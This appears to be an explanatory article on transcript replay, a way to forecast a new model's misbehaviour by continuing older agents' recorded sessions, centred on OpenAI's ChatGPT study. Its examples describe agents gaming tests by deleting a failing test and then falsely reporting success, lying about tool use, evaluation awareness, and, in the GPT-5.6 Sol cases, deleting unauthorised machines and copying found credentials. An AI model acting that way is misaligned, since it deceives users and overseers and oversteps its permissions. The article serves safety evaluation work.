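# Replaying real agent transcripts to test newer AI models

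## How a new model is branched from an old agent's transcript

Transcript replay tests a new AI model, before its release, on work that an older model did for real users. The tester takes the record of an old session, deletes everything after a chosen point and lets the new model continue from there. The method works for chat conversations and, with more difficulty, for agent sessions. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a shell, browser or file editor and reading their results before its next step. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method as part of the company's pre-release safety review. Researchers at ByteDance and Carnegie Mellon University, among others, have built related methods.

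Most safety tests use prompts written for testing, or real prompts chosen because an earlier model failed on them. These prompts are good for probing rare and severe failures, but they are poor at showing how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, and many of them look like tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that when a model acts on this awareness, its behaviour in tests can stop being a guide to its behaviour in deployment. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that evaluation awareness had already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, and avoiding it is a main reason for starting a test from real work.

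### A session cut at call 20

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build. The agent makes thirty tool calls. It reads the build log and the configuration files, then upgrades a library that the log points to, and the upgrade breaks two tests elsewhere in the project. By call 20 it has edited five files, its latest attempt has produced a new error, and the working directory is full of half-finished changes. At call 24 the agent deletes one of the broken tests. After call 30 it tells the programmer that the build passes.

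Some months later, the company that makes the agent wants to know what its next model would have done. The *trajectory* is the full record of the session: the user's messages, the model's turns, the tool calls and the tool results, in order. The tester keeps the trajectory up to the result of call 20 and discards the rest. The kept part is the *prefix*, and the cut is the *branch point*. The *source model* is the older model, which wrote the assistant turns in the prefix. The *candidate model* is the newer one, which now has to produce call 21. It may delete the test too, repair it, or stop and ask the programmer.

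The candidate's history contains twenty calls that it did not make, so the prefix is *off-policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions, and off-policy data are produced by some other policy. Generating a new continuation from a prefix is called *resampling*, and a tester can do it once or many times.

Rerunning the whole task tests how the candidate handles the job from the start, while continuing from call 20 tests what it does about a specific problem the old agent created. In a rerun, the candidate would receive the original request and the repository as it stood before call 1. It might never upgrade the library, in which case it would never face the two broken tests.

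*Resampling & Replay* documents software from Dreadnode, an AI security company. The software can resend one recorded request at low cost without running any tools, rerun a session from scratch, or branch from a chosen turn and let the agent continue with working tools on a restored copy of the files.

### The procedure

The steps below follow *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind OpenAI's method, with small adjustments for agent sessions.

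1. **Sample.** The tester draws sessions from recent use of the source model. Williams and colleagues drew only on users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving its models.
2. **Remove personal data.** An automatic process strips account identifiers and other identifying information before any further use.
3. **Cut.** The tester picks a branch point in each session and deletes everything after it.
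4. **Continue.** The candidate generates a continuation from each prefix, under settings as close as possible to those of the live product.
5. **Grade.** A *grader*, which is a language model with written instructions, labels each continuation as showing a given misbehaviour or not. Williams and colleagues first search the continuations for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed, add any they find, and then freeze the graders' instructions.
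6. **Compare.** The share of continuations with the misbehaviour is the forecast for the candidate. After release, the tester runs the same frozen graders on the candidate's real traffic and checks the forecast.

*Same-model replay*, in which the source model continues its own prefixes, is a useful addition to the last step. Only the surroundings have changed, so any gap between the replayed rate and the source model's real rate must come from the test set-up or chance.

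One continuation per prefix is enough to estimate an average rate. Sessions differ, and repeating the same session doesn't average out those differences, so a fixed number of continuations gives a better estimate when spread across many prefixes than when used to repeat a few. Repeats matter for questions about a single prefix, such as whether the candidate deletes the test after call 20 in one run out of fifty or in half of them.

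### Where to cut

A tester can choose branch points at random or pick them close to known failures. Williams and colleagues sample uniformly among the user turns in their data, keep the conversation through that user message and regenerate the response that followed. Because the sample represents ordinary use, the share of bad continuations can serve directly as a forecast of how often they will occur. The rule is awkward for agents. In the example, the programmer wrote only the opening request, so the cut would fall before call 1 and the replay would become a rerun. To branch from the mess at call 20, a tester needs a rule that also allows cuts between tool calls.

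Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDance*, took the opposite approach. They searched 252,557 sessions of two agent programs, Claude Code for coding and OpenClaw for general tasks, for places where the deployed model had done something undesirable, and cut the transcript just before that point. The exact cut depends on the decision being tested. In the build example, a test of a harmful action would end the prefix before call 24, where the agent deletes the test. A test of how the model responds to failure would end it after the error message, before the agent reacts. A test of honest reporting would include all the work and end just before the agent's closing claim that the build passes.

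The search yielded 4,125 such branch points. Nine recent models responded acceptably at 26.7% of them on average. They did much better where the next tool call only had to be well formed (67.9%) than where they needed to check something before going ahead (8.1%). Two human annotators both confirmed the intended misbehaviour in 84% of a sample of the branch points, so some do not test what they were meant to.

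Every branch point was chosen because the source model failed there in the recorded run, so these percentages don't predict how often a model will misbehave in use. They are also hard to compare with the source model's performance, because it might have done better on a second attempt. If a candidate passes at a quarter of the points, testers can't tell whether it is an improvement until they have also run the source model from the same prefixes.

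As a compromise, the tester can make sessions with failed tests five times as likely to enter the sample, then count each as one fifth of a session. The forecast stays valid because the tester knows the exact odds of selection. Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare failures, since a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a replay of one million.

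### How far to continue, and on which tool results

The shortest continuation is a single action. Min and colleagues grade only the candidate's next turn and don't execute the tool calls in it, which lets them use sessions that relied on private tools. Williams and colleagues also stop after one response in their chat experiments, and report that simulating further turns brought no meaningful improvement in early trials. A single action can be too little to judge an agent by. If the candidate's call 21 rereads the error log, the grader can't tell whether the candidate would have deleted the test three calls later.

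Longer continuations need tool results, and the recorded ones stop being usable almost at once. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured this by stopping coding agents partway through repairs of real software bugs, rebuilding the files, and letting either the same model or a different one continue. When a larger model took over from a smaller one 30% of the way through, its first command differed from the recorded one in 74% of cases, compared with 35% when the smaller model continued its own sessions. After the switch, only about 3% of the recorded later steps still applied, compared with 34% when the cut came 70% of the way through. The two models were small and solved almost none of the tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger agents. But stronger agents will probably also soon make calls for which the transcript has no results.

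The tester can instead run the tools live. Gonuguntla re-executed 11,702 recorded commands in fresh containers, and 99.99% of them returned the same exit code as before. But those commands came from tasks in a public benchmark that provides a ready-made environment for every problem. Replaying real sessions runs into *stale state*, meaning files, services, credentials or data that have changed or vanished since the recording. Dreadnode's tool restores the project's files from snapshots, but it cannot undo a network request or any other effect outside the working directory. Live tools can also be dangerous. Williams and colleagues point out that an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the damage the test was meant to forecast.

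The remaining option is a *tool simulator*, a language model that writes the result a tool call would probably have returned. It is safe and can answer any call, but it can make mistakes, and OpenAI's replay of internal coding sessions shows that it needs a lot of material to be convincing. Some replays give the model no tools. In *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark of evaluation awareness, the model under test can see the old tool calls in the history but can't make new ones.

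### What the replay measures

Let X be the candidate and Y the source. Write h for a prefix, D_Y(h) for the share of sampled prefixes from Y's sessions that are h, and p_X(misbehaviour | h) for the probability that X misbehaves when it continues from h. The replay measures

r(X→Y) = Σ_h D_Y(h) · p_X(misbehaviour | h).

The arrow, in the notation of Williams and colleagues, runs from the model that writes the continuation to the model whose sessions supply the prefixes. What the company wants to know is the rate once X is in use and produces its own histories:

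r(X) = Σ_h D_X(h) · p_X(misbehaviour | h).

Only the first factor differs. A simple case with two kinds of prefix shows how much that can matter. One kind ends in a messy state, like the one at call 20, with broken tests and half-finished edits, and the other ends in a clean state, with the work in order.

| State at the branch point | Share of source's sessions | Share of candidate's sessions | Chance that the candidate misbehaves |
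|---|---|---|---|
| Messy | 10% | 2% | 30% |
| Clean | 90% | 98% | 1% |

The replay forecast is 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.039, or 3.9%. The true rate is 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0158, or 1.58%. The forecast is about two and a half times the true rate, even though the tester has measured the candidate's behaviour in each state perfectly.

Subtracting one formula from the other gives the error:

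r(X→Y) − r(X) = Σ_h [D_Y(h) − D_X(h)] · p_X(misbehaviour | h).

With two states, the error is (0.10 − 0.02) × (0.30 − 0.01), or 2.32 percentage points. It disappears if both models get into messy states equally often, or if the new model behaves no worse in messy states than in clean ones. It is largest when the new model has become good at avoiding the situations in which it behaves badly. Suppose the source model also misbehaves in 30% of messy states and 1% of clean ones, for an overall rate of 3.9%. The replay then shows no change, even though releasing the new model would cut misbehaviour by more than half.

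Replay can also underestimate how often the candidate misbehaves. Suppose that in 5% of its sessions, the candidate is capable enough to finish the repair and go on to a deployment system whose credentials it found in the configuration files. The source model never got that far. The candidate misbehaves in 20% of these new states and in 1% of all others. No prefix from the source's sessions contains the new states, so the replay gives 1%, but the true rate is 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.01, or 1.95%. Replaying more old sessions does not help, because D_Y is zero for the new states.

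Same-model replay cannot detect either error, because the same model produces both the prefixes and the continuations. The shift can be measured only after release, when the candidate has real sessions of its own. OpenAI found that, for ChatGPT conversations, the shift contributed less to the largest forecast errors than flaws in the simulated environment did. Users also add to the shift by bringing different tasks to a more capable model. Both formulas assume that the candidate treats another model's history as it would treat its own, which may not hold if it detects that the text is not its own.

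### Why reweighting the old sessions fails

Before there were language-model agents, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2013) asked how the system that places advertisements on the search engine Bing would have performed over a past period with a different model inside. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, they showed how to use causal inference to predict the effects of changes to that system. Williams and colleagues cite this work as the precedent for their own.

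Bottou and colleagues describe two ways to evaluate a new model from stored data. One is to replay the data through the new model. This works for an image classifier because the tester can run it on old pictures and check its answers against known labels. Replay requires knowing every link between the changed part and the measured result. The other way is to keep the recorded outcomes and reweight each one according to how probable it would have been under the new model. Reweighting requires only the probabilities of the parts that changed, so the tester doesn't need to simulate the user.

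Transcript replay reruns what follows the branch point and leaves what came before as the source model made it. The obvious repair is to reweight the prefixes. Each one receives the weight w(h) = D_X(h) / D_Y(h), and then

r(X) = Σ_h D_Y(h) · w(h) · p_X(misbehaviour | h).

In the two-state example the weights are 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2 for messy prefixes and 0.98 / 0.90 ≈ 1.09 for clean ones, and the sum comes out at the correct 1.58%. But a real tester does not know how often the candidate gets into a mess. The weight has to come from the text of the prefix. If users and tools respond in the same way to the same history, their probabilities cancel, and what remains is one ratio per model turn, all multiplied together:

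w(h) = Π_t p_X(turn t | history) / p_Y(turn t | history).

This product makes the estimate unreliable for long transcripts. If the candidate is slightly less likely than the source to write each turn, with a ratio of 0.9, the weight after 50 turns is 0.9^50, or about 0.005. Nearly two hundred such prefixes count as much as one prefix with a weight of 1. The weights must average 1 across all of the source's sessions, so if most are tiny, a few rare sessions must have very large weights. The estimate then depends on whether the sample includes any of those sessions.

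The more widely the ratios vary, the more the effective sample size shrinks. Suppose each turn's ratio is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal chance, independently of the other turns. After 50 turns the sample has lost about 40% of its effective size, which is tolerable. If the ratios are 0.5 and 1.5 instead, a million 50-turn prefixes have an effective size of about fourteen. Wide ratios are more realistic because a turn in an agent's session is a whole command or message, and Gonuguntla takes the quick divergence between models as evidence that the ratios are far from 1 from the first step.

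The variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the length of the session, a problem Liu, Tang and colleagues named the curse of horizon in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018). *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that in bad cases the number of sessions needed doubles with every added step, even for a popular variant of the method that accepts some bias to reduce variance.

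Two further obstacles are specific to stored agent sessions. First, the probabilities may be unavailable. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a collection of logs can mix several models, prompts and agent versions. Second, reweighting needs overlap, meaning the source must have had some real chance of producing whatever the candidate would produce. Gonuguntla doubts that this holds when an action can be any text.

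Bottou and colleagues partly address missing overlap by discarding observations with extreme weights and reporting a range wide enough to cover what they lost. In the example with the deployment credentials, the weights would average 0.95 instead of 1 because 5% of the candidate's sessions lie outside the data. The true rate must therefore lie between 0.95% and 5.95%. For sessions of 50 turns with little overlap, nearly all of the candidate's sessions would fall outside the data, and the range would approach 0 to 100%.

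Liu and colleagues weight by state instead of by path. They illustrate this with a ring of positions on which one policy mostly steps clockwise and the other mostly counterclockwise. The paths differ greatly, so weights over whole paths explode, but both policies visit every position equally often. Weighting by position removes the long product. However, an agent's state is its entire transcript plus the files it has changed, and that combination almost never repeats. The tester would have to group prefixes into coarse classes, such as messy and clean, and find out how often the candidate reaches each.

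Full reruns can measure the candidate's share of messy states. A thousand reruns of the build-fixing task would put it at 2%, with a standard error of about 0.4 points. Combining that share with misbehaviour rates from a large replay gives the overall misbehaviour rate with a standard error of about 0.13 points, compared with 0.39 from counting misbehaviour in the thousand reruns alone. This gain in precision holds only if the messes the source model left resemble the ones the candidate makes for itself.

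## OpenAI's replay of ChatGPT conversations, and how well its forecasts held

OpenAI used replay to forecast how often its new models would misbehave, then counted how often they did so in real use. Because the study covers ChatGPT conversations and the new model wrote only one response in each, it gives direct evidence about forecasting in chat but only indirect evidence about agents that work through long tasks.

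The work began in December 2025 with *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog by Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll. A production evaluation is a test built from the traffic of a live product. OpenAI piloted the method before releasing GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and described it in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) claims only that the company's earlier research could predict whether a misbehaviour was about to become much more common. In their 2026 paper, Williams and colleagues tried to forecast the rate itself, which is harder, using the December post's list of misaligned behaviours with small refinements.

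### The conversations and the graders

The paper uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 for GPT-5.4. All four are "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Each forecast needs conversations from an earlier model, so four releases allow three forecasts. The sample excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI staff, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. It also excludes all traffic from the API and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it leaves out much agent use.

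Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, extremism or encouraging a user's emotional dependence. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool result, claiming to be working in the background, or presenting as fact something the model treated as false in its reasoning. GPT-5 Thinking, set to high reasoning effort, graded the last response in each conversation. For the dishonesty categories, it could also read the candidate's chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes the answer.

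The same graders label the replayed and the real responses, so grading that is somewhat too strict raises both rates, and they can still be compared. But a deception that doesn't show in the reasoning or the answer would be missing from both counts, and the forecast would look accurate despite missing it.

Most of these misbehaviours are rare. Their rates in GPT-5.4's real traffic ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses, so the team measured errors as ratios. For example, the error is a factor of 1.5 if the forecast is 10 and the outcome is 15, or the reverse. OpenAI reports that the median error across all forecasts was a factor of 1.5 and that the largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

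### When the team fixed its forecasts

The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were already in use. For GPT-5.4, it publicly registered its forecasts, scoring rule and statistical tests on March 6, before the model's release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The team did not look at the outcomes, which came from the second and third weeks after release, until April 21.

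OpenAI therefore made the main GPT-5.4 forecasts without seeing the results, but not before releasing the model. It called them preregistered in its announcement and did not mention the revision. The timing matters to anyone who wants to use replay to help decide whether to release a model, because only the March forecasts existed when OpenAI had to make that decision.

Williams and colleagues compared the replay with two simpler methods. The previous-rate baseline assumes that each misbehaviour will stay as common as it was with the last model. The hard-prompt baseline uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, real user prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, and covers nine kinds of disallowed content. The team converted hard-prompt scores into rates by fitting a line for each category, on log scales, to the scores and real rates of three earlier models, which is very few points for such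 a fit. GPT-5.4 passed every hard prompt on non-violent wrongdoing, and the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

### Predicting the direction of change

Across the nine kinds of disallowed content and three releases, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, compared with 7 for the hard prompts. For sexual content in GPT-5.2, the replay predicted a fall, but the real rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000. With the other tracked categories included, the replay was right about 84% of the large changes.

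The replay's lead over the hard prompts on the 13 large changes, 12 right to 7, overstates the gap between the two methods. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism, where every model passed every hard prompt, and the paper counts the resulting ties as wrong. Without extremism, the replay got 9 of 10 right and the hard prompts 7 of 10. Only four of the 13 changes come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blinded forecasts. The replay got all four right and the hard prompts two. On the 14 smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance, with 8 right for the replay and 9 for the hard prompts. Across all nine categories for GPT-5.4, including both large and small changes, each method got seven directions right.

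The result is still useful because large changes matter most to a developer. The direction of a change is also easier to predict than the rate, because the tester compares two replayed rates and any flaw that affects both models equally cancels out. When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, the real rate of harassment rose from 32.0 to 70.4 per 100,000. The replayed rate rose from 27.5 to 38.6, so the replay got the direction right but greatly underestimated the increase.

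### Predicting the rate

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale. This makes the forecasts look better than they are, because some misbehaviours are a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one model to the next, so even a crude method will get the ranking roughly right. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the paper's rates is about 0.88 for the replay and about 0.87 for simply reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

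The registered tests are more demanding. They score a forecast by how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were correct. When K of N responses show a misbehaviour and the forecast rate is p, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The team subtracted the baseline's score from the replay's in each category and averaged the differences. It then asked how often an average this favourable would arise if each difference were equally likely to have either sign. With nine categories there are only 512 combinations of signs, so the test can go through all of them.

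Williams and colleagues report the outcome for each version of the GPT-5.4 forecasts:

| Version | Categories where replay beat the previous rate | p-value | Categories where replay beat hard prompts | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Corrected, outcomes seen | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

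The last row corrects two mistakes that the team found after looking at the outcomes. One was a bug in the hard-prompt estimates, and fixing it made that baseline stronger. The other was a copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which the registration gave as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Although 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, the team says this result should not count as confirmatory because it made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts passed neither test.

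No version gives statistical evidence that replay forecasts better than the previous model's rate. The rates for individual categories show why the average is so close.

| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 responses) | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
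| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, and the replay forecast its new rate to within 5%. A forecast that assumed the previous rate would have missed the increase. But common misbehaviours count most in the score, and the replay's poor forecast for fabricated facts roughly cancelled this advantage. Excluding fabricated facts would make the replay better on average than the previous rate, while excluding lying about tools would make it much worse. The fabricated-facts figures may be unreliable, because OpenAI suspects that its removal of personal data causes false positives in that category. Even so, dropping the category after seeing its result would be cherry-picking.

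The replay had a smaller error than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues attribute this to a fixed bias in their simulation, which matters most where the true rate has hardly changed. However, splitting the categories this way favors the replay, because the previous rate is by definition off by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category that counts as changed. A tester also doesn't know before release which rates will change.

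Hard prompts instead test how a model behaves under stress, and the results can differ a good deal from its behavior in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August system card for a ChatGPT update, reports that the self-harm score dropped from 0.967 to 0.901 when simulated users put the model under pressure over long conversations. Online experiments with the same model showed no increase in undesirable responses. The card's disallowed-content section gives scores on hard prompts but no replay forecast like those OpenAI published for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

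### Environment error and prefix error

After GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues added a same-model replay of it and made three comparisons to separate simulation errors from errors due to the old conversations.

1. **Environment error.** They compared GPT-5.4 on its own prefixes with GPT-5.4 in real use. A gap points to the simulation.
2. **Prefix error.** They compared GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's prefixes with GPT-5.4 on its own. Both rates come from the same simulation, so a gap points to the conversations.
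3. **Full error.** They compared GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's prefixes, which is the forecast, with GPT-5.4 in real use.

The errors multiply:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old prefixes / rate on own prefixes) × (rate on own prefixes / real rate).

The environment and prefix errors can also cancel, so a good forecast is weak evidence of a good simulation. Suppose the real rate is 30 per 100,000, the rate on the model's own prefixes is 15, and the forecast from old prefixes is 25. The environment error halves the rate and the prefix error multiplies it by about 1.7, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.2.

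The largest errors for GPT-5.4 came mainly from the environment. A perfect simulation would have reduced the worst error from 21 times to about 2.5 times. The team suspects the main cause was that it generated the replayed responses with different software from what serves ChatGPT users. It says it has since fixed this problem, but the paper gives no new ChatGPT forecast from the repaired version, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

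Both rates in the prefix comparison come from the flawed simulation, so the figure of 2.5 times depends on the assumption that the simulation shows any difference the prefixes would make in real use. If the simulation almost eliminates some behaviour, it may also hide that difference.

Prefix error also reflects the time between the two sets of conversations, as well as the change of model. GPT-5.2's conversations ended on January 31 and GPT-5.4's began on March 12, and people may have asked different questions in March. In the median category, rates varied more within one model's period of use than from one model to the next, though updates to the instructions OpenAI gives its models may explain part of this. In the categories that varied most, the change of model mattered more. The team had sampled from long periods and now thinks the most recent conversations would probably have been better.

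Same-model replay of GPT-5.2 could have measured part of the environment error before GPT-5.4's release. GPT-5.2's rate of harassment was 37.6 per 100,000 in replay but 56.0 in reality, so the simulation produced too little harassment. Raising the forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 in the same proportion gives 54.4, much closer to the real 63.4. For sexual content, though, the same kind of adjustment moves the forecast from 92.1 to 81.4, further from the real 110.2. Across the nine kinds of disallowed content, it would have cut the typical error only from a factor of about 1.5 to about 1.4.

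OpenAI published this kind of same-model comparison when it used replay for its next release. Based on the gaps between GPT-5.4's replayed and real rates, OpenAI called the method "still experimental" and said its biases were sometimes significant.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched the web. A model asked for the monthly payment on a loan, for example, might enter the calculation as a search query and treat the result as something it had looked up. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was that model's most common form of misalignment in the study. OpenAI knows of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic of these four models.

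Williams and colleagues checked whether a replay would have revealed calculator hacking before the release. They had GPT-5.1 continue conversations that GPT-5 had held, then ran an automatic search for unfamiliar misbehaviour over the responses. The search would have found it. GPT-5's own responses did not need to contain the behaviour, because GPT-5.1 produced it when given the same questions. This is an advantage over a test set built from known failures. But this is only one success, the behaviour was common, and the team already knew about it when they ran the search.

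For GPT-5.4, the replay badly underestimated the same behaviour. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. The real rate had roughly tripled from GPT-5.2's 11.0, whereas the forecast implied a fall to less than a sixth of that level.

Chance cannot explain the miss. With about 200,000 prefixes, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases, while the real rate would have produced about 70. The use of old conversations cannot fully explain it either. If prefix error was at most about 2.5 times in every category, GPT-5.4 would have shown the behaviour at most about 4 times per 100,000 on its own prefixes. The remaining factor of eight or more must come from the simulation. The paper does not identify the exact cause, but the behaviour consists of misusing a tool, so it could easily be distorted by differences between the simulated environment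 and the live product.

The miss also weakens the result for GPT-5.1. The team assumed in its registered plan that its search would catch any new misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the replay would have contained about three cases, so the search could easily have missed a behaviour that went on to occur once in every 2,800 real responses.

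### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average, but more than a third of such samples would contain none. For a 95% chance of at least one case, the rate has to be about three times as high, or one in 67,000. In a service that handles a billion messages a day, a failure at OpenAI's limit would occur about 5,000 times a day.

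Finding an unknown kind of failure takes more cases than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues calculated how common a new misbehaviour must be for their search of GPT-5.4's real traffic to find it reliably. They required ten cases in about 700,000 responses, allowed for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, and accepted a 5% risk of missing any of them, which leaves a 0.5% risk for each kind. A misbehaviour expected to occur 20 times has about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, so the threshold is 20 in 700,000, or one in 35,000.

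The search found nothing new above that threshold, which applies to real traffic after release, when the sample was largest. A replay of 200,000 conversations under the same rules would reliably find only failures that occur at least once in 10,000 responses. Both figures depend on the assumption that ten cases are always enough for the search to detect a failure, and calculator hacking is the only evidence for that.

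### WildChat, a public substitute

Outside testers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested a public alternative. WildChat is a collection of about a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, published with users' consent. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response to 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

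The old conversations could still bring out faults specific to a new model. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about the same rate as in real use. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's chain of thought. In the main study, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

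WildChat was least accurate on the six kinds of misbehaviour that Sheahan and Carroll consider closest to agent work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work. They report that errors there were about 37 times those in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all misalignment categories, so the finding that WildChat did worse on these six is more reliable than the size of the gap. About two thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Such conversations contain little of the tool use in which these failures arise.

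### Why the results don't carry over to agents

The simulated environment was the weakest part of replay in the ChatGPT study. Agents depend on their environment far more than chat models do, since a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls while a ChatGPT response may involve a few web searches. OpenAI therefore built a separate tool simulator for its Codex experiment.

The reassuring result about prefixes may not hold for agents either. In a chat, the user writes a new message before every response, which keeps the old and new conversations similar whichever model is answering. An agent may receive one request and then write almost everything that follows except the tool results, so its prefixes depend much more on which model produced them. The models in the study were also closely related, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still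 work after a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

The study forecasts misbehaviour per response, which is close to what a user of a chat model experiences, but an agent's session can contain many steps. If an agent had a 0.01% chance of doing something harmful at each of 300 independent steps, about 3% of its sessions would contain a harmful act. In practice the steps aren't independent, since one bad edit can lead to another or prompt the agent to stop and repair the damage. A forecast for a single step cannot show which will happen.

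## OpenAI's replay of internal coding sessions, and the problem of rebuilding tools and files

A coding agent works with files, accounts and online services that keep changing after its session ends. Suppose a tester returns to the build-fixing session three months later. At call 22 of the original session, the source model tried to download an older version of the library, but the package server timed out. Two calls later, the model deleted the broken test.

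The candidate continues from call 20, with access to the project as it stands today. It reruns the tests, and they pass because a colleague repaired them weeks ago. It requests a new log from the build server, but the request fails because the session's access token has expired. It retries the download that timed out, and this time it works. Then it opens the issue tracker to find out what the broken test was for. The source model never did that, so the transcript contains no result for the call.

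Stale state can raise or lower the measured rate of misbehaviour. The repaired tests and the working download could lower it, because the first removes the problem that the tester wanted to study and the second gives the candidate an honest way to fix the build that the source model didn't have. The expired token could raise it by adding an obstacle that wasn't in the real session, since Williams and colleagues report that unexpected tool failures often induce misalignment.

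OpenAI's June 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol describes two cases of this kind from live use inside the company. In one, a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The agent couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working copies of code. In the other, a remote job could not read its cloud files, and the agent searched hidden caches for credentials and copied them to the remote machine. If the named machines had disappeared or a token had expired by the time of a replay, the replay would recreate these situations by accident and could make the candidate model look worse than it is.

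A typical agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change something outside the conversation, and testers often can't exactly rebuild everything those calls touch. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems instead would let it do real damage during the test.

### Four ways to answer a tool call

A tester can return the recorded result, run the call live, run it on a restored copy of the files, or have a language model write the result. For the candidate's four calls, the methods give different answers:

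| Candidate's call | Recorded result | Live tools | Restored snapshot | Tool simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the tests after a new edit | Failures from before the edit | Result for today's code | Correct result | A guess |
| Download the older library | Timeout, as in the original | Success | No network | A timeout or a success |
| Fetch a new log from the build server | None | Refusal, because the token has expired | No network | A plausible log |
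| Look up the test in the issue tracker | None | Today's entry | No network | An invented entry |

Replaying recorded tool results is safe and takes little compute, because no tools run. The results are usable only while the candidate repeats the source model's calls, and it often departs from them at the first step. Even when a call matches, the recorded result can be wrong. If the candidate repairs the broken test and then reruns the tests with the same command the source model used, the recorded output still lists the failures from before the repair. The candidate would then react to a failure that didn't happen in its own run, and the grader would judge that reaction.

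Live tools return real results, but those results reflect the present rather than the time of the original session, and the calls have real consequences. If a customer-service agent issued a refund in the original session, repeating the call refunds the card a second time, so replaying even a correct action can cause harm. A tester can use test accounts instead, but these lack the customer's history, which makes the replay somewhat less realistic.

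A snapshot is a saved copy of the agent's working environment. The tester restores it in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs, and can make a separate copy for each continuation. A hundred runs can start from the same half-finished edits without affecting one another. Local commands return real results, even after edits that the source model never made.

The snapshot has to come from the right moment. A commit, a saved version in the project's history, would miss the five files the agent had edited by call 20 if nobody had committed them. If the only snapshot dates from before call 1, the tester has to rerun the first twenty calls to reach the branch point, and any call that used the network may now return a different result. A snapshot also covers only the container. The issue tracker and the build server would need their own snapshots, and they often belong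 to other companies.

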